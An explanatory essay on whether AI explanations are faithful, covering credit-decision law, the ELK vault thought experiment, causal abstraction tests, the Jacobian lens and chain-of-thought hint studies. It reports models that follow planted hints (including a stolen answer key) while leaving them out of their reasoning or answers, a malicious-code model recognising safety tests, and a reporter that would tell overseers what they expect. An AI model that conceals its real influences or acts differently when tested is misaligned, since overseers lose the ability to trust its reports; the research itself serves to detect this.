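The long-winded agent told no lies. A bank could use counterfactual explanations in the same way that the other agent used selective comparisons of routes. Suppose the bank's model refused our applicant but would have approved the same application from a man. The bank could truthfully tell her that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and never mention her sex. A program that searches only for useful advice would also leave out her sex, because she can't easily change it, even if nobody at the bank intended to hide it.

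*Explanation hacking* is Sullivan's term for using the flexibility of these methods to show people only the explanations they will find agreeable. It is harder to detect than a false statement because every explanation shown may be accurate. It may also be hard to say who is to blame. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between honest error and deliberate deception, in which organisations know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them.

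### What the law requires

The main European case on refused credit began when an Austrian phone operator denied a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information, and another court then had to decide what the company had to tell her. That court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

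The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must concisely and intelligibly describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* adds that she should be able to assess how changes in her data would affect the result.

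The court also said that handing over an algorithm is not enough. A formula might be a perfectly accurate description of the procedure, but most people could not use it to find out how the company treated their data or whether it made a mistake. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must instead give the information to a court or data protection authority.

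In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The ruling went further than they expected, and a single counterfactual may not satisfy it. A customer told "You would have passed with £45,000" learns about one change in her data but very little about the procedure. The ruling is also hard to satisfy when a system works in a way no person could follow, because the explanation must be intelligible and describe what the company actually did.

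Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. LIME could at best supply part of this, because it describes how the model reached a score but not whether a bank employee looked at the score or could have overruled it.

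American law addresses faithfulness more directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, and the commentary uses the age of a car as an example. Because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself, it applies to complicated models regardless of the regulator's current guidance on AI.

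The commentary lets lenders choose how to select the main reasons. It accepts, for example, picking the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points, this gives the same ranking as SHAP, because in an additive model, as Lundberg and Lee show, a factor's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. The method works well for a scorecard because each factor's points are separate. But 15 of the 30 points our applicant lost come from a combination of factors, which a list of separate factors cannot report accurately.

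### Understanding, contest and a better result

These standards protect different interests. A US notice that lists "income" and "debts" helps an applicant spot a mistake, such as a debt she has already repaid, and may reveal a reason that the lender is not allowed to use. It need not state how high an income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation gives that figure, but it may omit the reason she would most want to contest. The European ruling is meant to help applicants understand and contest decisions, and its requirement about changes in the data also gives her some help with her next application.

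Sullivan thinks lenders should keep advice about how to get a loan next time separate from explanations of why they refused one. The advice can leave out the main reason for the refusal, provided the lender makes clear that it is advice. The lender goes wrong when it lets an applicant mistake the advice for an explanation of why the model rejected her application.

Advice also has a political drawback, Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency*, which is about governments that use algorithms. Counterfactual explanations give people more power to get what they want, but a person who receives one can't examine the reasons behind it and can only decide whether to comply. If she needs the result badly enough, she has little choice. Pamuk imagines a child protection system telling parents to move house if they want to keep their child. Parents who comply also make the system's predictions more accurate,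 which makes it harder to reform.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes such explanations could amount to public justification. Like the customer in Binns's insurance example, our applicant could fully understand her explanation and still object to the rule. Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole, by explaining how it distributes benefits and burdens and which politically agreed standards it has to meet. If the bank's model favours men, a comparison of many applicants would show it, but our applicant might never learn this from her own explanation, however carefully she read it.

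## Testing whether a report matches what the system computed

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations use only a credit model's inputs and outputs, so they can match its decisions and still give the wrong reason. Someone with access to the model can also inspect the numbers it computes between the application and the score, and change them to see the effect. This is a stricter test of faithfulness, but it works only if people can work out what the numbers represent.

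### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs the machinery of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI looks for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

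One such sequence might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could hardly predict what the camera would show after the theft without representing the theft somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues argue that, in this limited sense, the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone, and they wanted a way to extract such knowledge.

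The obvious approach is to add a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers need correct answers to train it on, so they use easy cases, where a weaker AI runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly in hard cases.

Training could produce either of two very different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of linked variables. The human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for what is at each point in space.

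The *direct translator* finds where the predictor locates the diamond and converts that location into the human's terms. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers with that.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
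| Obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden from the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

Training rewards a reporter for matching the human's answers. In the easy cases (the first two rows), both reporters match perfectly and so score the same. If the training data included a hidden theft labelled with the human's mistaken answer, training would favour the human simulator.

The human simulator's answers are plausible but not faithful, and they are unusually hard to detect because they match what the audience would have believed anyway. An agency could tailor the simulator to each citizen, and every citizen might find its unfaithful account of a decision convincing.

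### Attempts to separate the reporters

Christiano and colleagues looked for solutions by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to imagine a case where it fails. They rejected a method after a single failure, even an unlikely one, because they wanted a method that would still work on systems far more capable than people.

The first idea was to have a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't think of. A reporter that simulates these observers would be penalized for saying that nothing is wrong. But a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check all hundred would answer correctly in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

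AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, so that they could label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that gradient descent, the automatic adjustment by which neural networks learn, may pick up some knowledge using less computing power than any process people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computing power to train, so the assistants could run out before they had taught people everything the vault's AI had learned.

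A more radical proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could then use it to predict the footage but not to answer the question they care about.

Others have tried changing the training reward instead of adding data. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's internal state, so developers could reward a reporter whose answers change when that state changes. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, gives a counterexample in *ELK prize results*. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a human would consider possible given the footage. Its answers would change with the state without reporting anything about it.

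The 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* also studies the problem experimentally. It looks for patterns inside language models that might indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. It detects them with a probe, a classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. If people supply the training labels, however, a probe may learn to predict what people believe instead of what is true.

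None of these counterexamples shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. But their argument shows that a reporter's good record on questions people can answer is weak evidence that it is honest on questions they can't.

### Intervening and simplifying

The direct translator depends on a map from the predictor's variables to the human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any map that fits may find the human simulator instead. Researchers therefore need a standard for what makes a map good.

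Causal abstraction offers such a standard. It counts a short model as a faithful summary of a detailed system if the two respond to changes in the same way. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the idea with two routes to the same place:

1. Make a change in the detailed system, let it run, and simplify the result.
2. Simplify the change, make it in the short model, and let that run.

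If *L* is the detailed system, *H* the short model, and *i* a change, the condition is

τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*)

where τ simplifies states and ω simplifies changes. The equation has to hold for every change under consideration.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of a vote with 99 voters and two advertisements. The detailed model records every vote, and the short one records only the totals for three groups of 33 and which side won. Within each group, the advertisements affect everyone in the same way. Someone can run an advertisement in the detailed model and add up the votes, or run it in the short model, and get the same result. But if someone changes the third voter's vote by hand, it isn't clear what change in the short model would match. Beckers and Halpern therefore allow only changes to the advertisements when comparing the models.

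The result of a test can depend on which changes the testers make. Suppose that in one machine the first switch controls the second, while in another the two switches are independent. If the testers of the second machine only flip both switches together, each machine can pass as a simplification of the other. Beckers and Halpern also show that two unrelated models can pass in the same way if testers make no changes and consider only one situation. They responded with stricter definitions, in which the map between states determines which changes correspond.

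*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to neural networks. It shows that three operations are enough to turn detailed variables into simpler ones: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable. It illustrates the last with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

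To test a short model of a network, researchers often use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, then on a second, and copy part of its internal state from the second run into the first. They choose the part that supposedly holds one of the short model's variables. They then make the matching swap in the short model and compare the two outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree:

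accuracy = swaps with the same output / all swaps

A score of 100% on every possible swap would mean that the short model responds exactly as the network does. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that this rarely happens in practice, so the score is used to measure how closely the two match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. The test examines the steps between input and output, whereas Sullivan's *elimination* rule removes factors from the input.

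### A flood barrier for one of two towns

Suppose a government can afford one flood barrier, and a system chooses whether to build it in Town A or Town B. A barrier protects its town but sends more water to people downstream. The system scores each town as the damage avoided minus the cost and the downstream harm, all in millions of pounds.

| Town | Damage avoided | Cost | Downstream harm | Score |
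|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Town A gets the barrier. The government tells citizens that the barrier goes to the town where it would prevent more damage. This explanation is short and easy to check, and it predicts the choice correctly.

Then a new survey raises Town A's downstream harm to 45. Town A's score falls to 100 − 40 − 45 = 15, so the barrier goes to Town B, but the government's account still predicts that Town A will get it. The account left out the cost and the downstream harm. Leaving out the cost didn't affect the prediction, because it is 40 for both towns and cancels out. The prediction failed because the account left out the downstream harm, which was a difference-maker.

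Interchange interventions could reveal this, depending on which ones the testers try. Suppose they copy in Town A's damage figure from four other runs and change nothing else. Town B's score stays at 20 each time.

| Damage figure copied into Town A | Choice according to the account | System's choice when A's harm is 30 | System's choice when A's harm is 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | B | B (A scores −10) | B (A scores −25) |
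| 70 | B | B (A scores 0) | B (A scores −15) |
| 95 | A | A (A scores 25) | B (A scores 10) |
| 120 | A | A (A scores 50) | A (A scores 35) |

The account scores 100% if the testers start from the original figures and 75% if they start from the new ones. Even the 100% depends on luck, because with a damage figure of 85 and the original harm, Town A would score 15 and lose, although it would still have more damage to avoid than Town B.

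A percentage also doesn't show whom the errors affect. The account is wrong when downstream harm decides the outcome, and the people living downstream are most likely to object. They would learn from the account that the barrier protects the town with more to lose, but not that the system had weighed the harm to them, or how.

The government could fix the account by saying that it builds the barrier in the town where the damage avoided minus the downstream harm is greater. This difference is 70 for one town and 60 for the other before the survey, and 55 and 60 after it, so the revised account predicts both choices. It works as long as the two barriers cost the same.

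Another account would work whatever the barrier costs. The government could merge cost and downstream harm into a single figure called "drawbacks", and say that the barrier goes to the town where the damage avoided exceeds the drawbacks by more. Beckers and Halpern warn against merging variables when different combinations with the same total lead to different outcomes. Here, combinations with the same total always lead to the same outcome, because the system uses only the sum. The account would therefore pass every interchange intervention on its variables.

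Downstream residents could still object to the short account. The system treats a million pounds of flood damage to their homes as equal to a million pounds of building costs. Some residents may think flooding someone's home is worse than spending public money, and the word "drawbacks" hides the fact that the system weighs the two equally. So a short account can respond to changes exactly as the system does and still leave out what some citizens need to judge it.

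### Maps that fit any network

In the flood example, everyone knows where the system stores each figure, but a neural network usually spreads a quantity over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple case where a model stores two values as a pair of numbers rotated by 20 degrees. Neither number matches either value, but rotating the pair back recovers both.

*Distributed alignment search* looks for such a rotation automatically. Researchers propose a short account, and the program adjusts the rotation until swaps inside the network have the effects the account predicts. The program therefore searches for evidence that supports the account, and with a flexible enough map it may find some regardless of what the network does.

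Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If nothing restricts the map, any algorithm matches any neural network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Some state of each layer can produce any output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
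- The network gives the right answers on the task, and so agrees with the algorithm.

Roughly, a powerful enough map can recover the whole input from the network's state and then produce whatever state leads to the output the algorithm requires. In that case, the testers credit the network with computation that the map performs.

The last assumption means that the theorem covers algorithms that give the same answers as the network. This is when testers need to look inside the network. Suppose that in every test case, counting the people harmed downstream would lead to the same choice of town as adding up the value of the property there. With an unrestricted map, the government could get a perfect score for an account based on people even if its system used only property values.

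Sutter and colleagues found good matches even for networks that could not do the task. In one task, a model had to finish a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. But with a flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before training, when their parameters were still random. Since these models had learned nothing yet, their perfect scores must have come from the map.

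On another task, checking whether pairs of inputs were equal, flexible maps scored over 80% on random networks. One of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried stayed near 50% with every map, and they think even their flexible map wasn't powerful enough for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a program may not find it.

Sutter and colleagues suggest several ways to restrict the search. If researchers have reason to think that a network stores a quantity linearly, as in the rotation example, they can allow only linear maps. Otherwise they have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to do this and advise deciding case by case. Researchers should also test the map on new material. A flexible map that did well on the mango task failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. It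 is also sensible to run the same search on an untrained network and see how much lower the score is.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In the mango experiment, their scores followed the network's real performance more closely than those of flexible maps, but sometimes exceeded it, so a linear map may also partly learn the task itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

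A linear map may also miss quantities that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some networks do this, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers as a helix. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that there was no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, and that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive for brains.

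Even a well-earned score leaves open whether other explanations also fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines this question, and Sutter and colleagues cite it for showing that many algorithms can match one network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under changes does not show where in the network each variable sits. An official could know that an account mentioning downstream harm fits the barrier system without knowing which part computes the harm.

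### Reading internal states in words

All of these tests require someone to propose an account first. Researchers have recently tried to read words directly from a model's internal states rather than asking the model to explain itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced one such method, the Jacobian lens, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

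A language model processes text in layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. At the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to an earlier state would affect the final state, both immediately and at later points in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. For a state *h* at a given layer, the lens then computes

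lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

where *J* is the table of averaged effects, norm rescales the result, *W* is the table that the model itself uses to score words, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the state generally disposes the model to say, now or later.

When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In another model, trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the representations of those two words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before.

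Experiments like this show that the words play a part in the model's computation. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in this part of the model, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the whole set of word-like patterns was blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. *J-Space*, an explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

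The lens has one clear advantage over the vault's reporter, which is that it isn't trained on human answers and so isn't rewarded for copying human judgments. But it shows what a model is disposed to say, which may not be what the model's decision depends on. A language model might well represent both that the diamond is gone and that a viewer would think it was still there. The lens could show words for both, and researchers would have to intervene on the model to find out which one affected the decision.

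Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. Its basic form covers only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, though they have extensions for longer phrases. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. Most of the model's processing, including much of what it needs for grammar and simple facts, happens outside the patterns the lens picks out.

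It is also hard to tell from a list of words how the concepts relate. If the barrier system were a language model and the lens showed "downstream" and "harm", the system might have subtracted the harm from the score, or represented it without using it in the score. Swapping one word's pattern for another's, as Gurnee and colleagues do, could help show which happened, but someone still has to decide which swaps to try.

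Developers can also change which words appear in a model's internal states. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its internal states even when nobody interrupted it, and its behaviour improved. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, so in this case the words reflected a real change. An auditor would need to repeat this removal test before relying on similar words in another system.

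Superhuman reasoning raises a further difficulty because the lens ranks entries in a vocabulary drawn from human language. If a system chose barrier sites using a concept that no one has named, the lens could at best show words for related concepts. Its list would not show whether those words were exact or only the nearest available. Christiano and colleagues considered the same problem in a world model that predicts the camera footage perfectly but does not represent diamonds.

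## Reasoning models' explanations of their own answers

Few citizens could use the word lists that the Jacobian lens produces, but reasoning models write something easier to read. Developers train these language models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is usually in ordinary prose and can look like the notes of a careful person solving a problem.

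Users of several commercial models see only a summary of the chain of thought. If the chain of thought leaves out part of the model's computation, the summary simplifies an account that was already incomplete. When the summary doesn't mention a factor, a reader can't tell whether the summary left it out, the chain of thought never contained it, or the model never used it.

Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

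### What the text does for the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it reads everything written so far, does a limited amount of computation, and carries nothing forward except the token it adds. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. They would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else understood, and would leave much of their thinking unwritten.

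Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can work out each number from the earlier ones by multiplying the first by the last, the second by the second-last, and so on, and adding up the results:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but someone who sees only those five numbers can't tell what rule the program uses. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Its notes would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but anyone who read the notes literally would be misled.

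A chain of thought can therefore be essential to an answer without explaining it. The example shows only that this is possible, and a model that learned to write from human text may well use most words in their ordinary sense. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) reviews evidence on how models use the text. On some tasks, replacing the chain of thought with meaningless filler preserves much of its benefit, and a model's internal states can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the text reaches that answer. Wang concludes that the text usually gives only a partial view of the reasoning.

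Wang makes an exception for tasks that require written steps, and for systems that developers build so that the answer depends on those steps. For example, a model can translate a question into formal steps, and a separate program can then compute the answer from them. An agency could use such a system to calculate a pension, but it would be much harder to use one to judge whether a parent is neglecting a child.

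### The hint test

Researchers have no complete record of a model's reasoning to compare with its chain of thought. They can, however, add a factor themselves and see whether the text mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
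4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

In these cases the hint makes a difference to the answer, and the testers know this because they planted it. Someone testing a credit model has to guess which factors might have mattered. The hint test removes the need to guess, but only for the hint itself.

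In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of the test. They suggested answers to models, or arranged example questions so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Both changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention either.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that changed their answers. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length was a poor guide to which explanations to trust. When training made a model rely on hints more often to earn its reward, the model acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

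Young repeated the test with 498 questions on academic subjects and 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought depended on the hint.

| Hint | What the model reads | Cases | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |
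| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question appear to contain the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Professor | A Stanford expert believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not reliably higher for larger models. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment, and possibly an updated version of the model.

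The two hints that models acknowledged least both involve social pressure. An agency's files could easily contain similar hints, such as a note that a senior official suspects fraud or a record of how the system decided an earlier claim. A model might follow the note and then cite only the claimant's income and savings when explaining its decision.

The kind of hint can affect how often a model acknowledges it even more than in these figures. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

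Other researchers ran more than 9,000 tests on 11 models and found that the models almost never mentioned hints unprompted. When the researchers asked directly, the models reported noticing the hints. Hints about the user's preferences changed the most answers, and the models mentioned them least.

Chains of thought can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines cases where a model reached its answer by a blatantly illogical step and did not admit it. Human reviewers confirmed this in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 when the same model used extended reasoning, and in 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its own confirmed cases, but also in 40 of the other 56 questions, so its warnings would not have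 helped a reader much.

Hint-based tests may be less informative for newer models. A LessWrong post on these tests quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. A model that ignores hints produces few cases to score, and how it handles other influences remains unknown.

### From the chain of thought to the answer

Young's main results concern the chain of thought, but many people read only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words connected with each hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint.

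| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

When the chain of thought contained such words, the final answer left them out 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme, using them in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 final answers. Models were most open about the professor, whom they mentioned in both the chain of thought and the final answer in 58.8% of those cases. They usually left a stolen answer key out of the final answer.

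Word searches are crude. The list also included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning about a science question without referring to the hint, and a search misses paraphrases. But the gap between the two texts is so large that these errors probably don't explain all of it.

Young suggests that the gap comes from training, not from an intention to deceive. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave out of it anything that would look suspicious, but keep that material in the chain of thought, where it helps the model reach the answer.

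A summary of the chain of thought could reveal more of what influenced an answer than the final answer does. The company that runs the model could check that its summaries include every influence the chain of thought mentions. Young did not test commercial summaries, so these figures don't show how often those summaries leave such influences out. Even a perfect summary would have missed the hint in the 11.8% of cases where the words appeared in neither the chain of thought nor the final answer.

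### What counts as a mention

Measured faithfulness also depends on how it is checked. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave the 69.7% already mentioned.

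The methods disagreed most about cases involving a professor's opinion. The search and panel together classified 97.3% of them as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only 53.9% that way. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that a professor prefers answer B, says it will solve the problem independently, and then reasons its way to B. A phrase search detects the mention of the professor and counts the text as faithful. A stricter judge counts it as unfaithful because the text doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

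The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. Young concludes that rates from studies with different methods can't be meaningfully compared. This also applies to the 25% and 39% from 2025. A claimant who wants to know why her claim failed needs the stricter standard, because an explanation that mentioned the senior official's note but wrongly described it as set aside would mislead her about the reason.

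### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Some researchers think the hint test measures the wrong thing. Young notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be informative even when they are unfaithful. Young's results partly support this, since the chain of thought often mentioned a hint that the final answer left out.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test does not distinguish an unfaithful account from an incomplete one. A model does a lot of computation in parallel, which a chain of thought has to compress into linear text, so leaving out the hint may be like leaving out any other detail.

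They supported this with three small models, which they tested on commonsense and science questions. The hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then measured two effects of the hint on the probability of the hinted answer:

- The *direct effect* is the change when they add the hint to the question but keep the chain of thought that the model wrote without it.
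- The *indirect effect* is the change when they leave the hint out of the question but insert the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing it.

Suppose the hinted answer starts at a probability of 10%. If it rises to 30% in the first case and to 25% in the second, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 15. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and every set of questions, even though none of these chains of thought mentioned the professor. So the chains of thought influenced the answers and were not merely made up afterwards.

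This is good evidence that the text helps the model reach its answer. It is less help to the reader, who sees an argument for the hinted answer and can't tell that the hint shaped the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model might mention the hint if it had several attempts. If a model follows the hint in *n* attempts and mentions it in *c* of them, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

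faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the average came close to 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. With two subtler or more mechanical hints, more attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many of the explanations were incomplete and not unfaithful.

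The measure makes models look better than they would to someone who receives only one explanation. If a model mentions the hint in 10 of 100 attempts, the formula gives a 10% chance that a single attempt mentions it, but an 84% chance that at least one of sixteen does. A claimant gets one letter, which would leave out the reason nine times out of ten.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) later added reasoning models to their experiments and got similar results. They claim only that an omission doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful. They are right that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. But the hint changed the outcome, so omitting it would still be a mistake under Strevens's rule. It would also be a mistake for a hiring model influenced by an applicant's race to describe only her experience. Zaman and Srivastava suggest combining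 chains of thought with methods that examine a model's internal states, which can look for influences the text doesn't mention.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Another test of an explanation is how well it helps people predict the model's answers to related questions, a measure called *counterfactual simulatability*. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

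*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) divides this into two measures. *Precision* is the proportion of correct guesses among the questions that the explanation lets a reader answer:

precision = correct guesses / questions the explanation lets the reader answer

*Generality* is how varied those questions are. If a reader used an explanation to predict the model's answers to eight questions and got six right, the explanation's precision would be 75%. But if all eight questions were about dolphins, she would have learned little about how the model answers questions about other animals.

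In experiments in 2023, leading models often gave explanations that left people with wrong expectations about the models' behavior. An explanation's precision, meaning how often the expectations it creates are right, did not correlate with its plausibility, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make them more useful for prediction.

A reader may also guess the model's answers without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore runs the test in two phases, to see whether the explanation improves people's predictions. Prediction is harder when the output is a piece of writing. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of a report on the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

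This test, like comparing a short account with a system's decisions, lets people check an explanation without following the reasoning, but it can miss an influence that the testers don't vary. Zaman and Srivastava similarly point out that an explanation can be good enough to predict the answer from and still not mention the hint.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers could try instructing a model to mention any hint it finds. In the tests on 11 models, forcing models to report hints worked, but they also reported hints that weren't there and answered less accurately.

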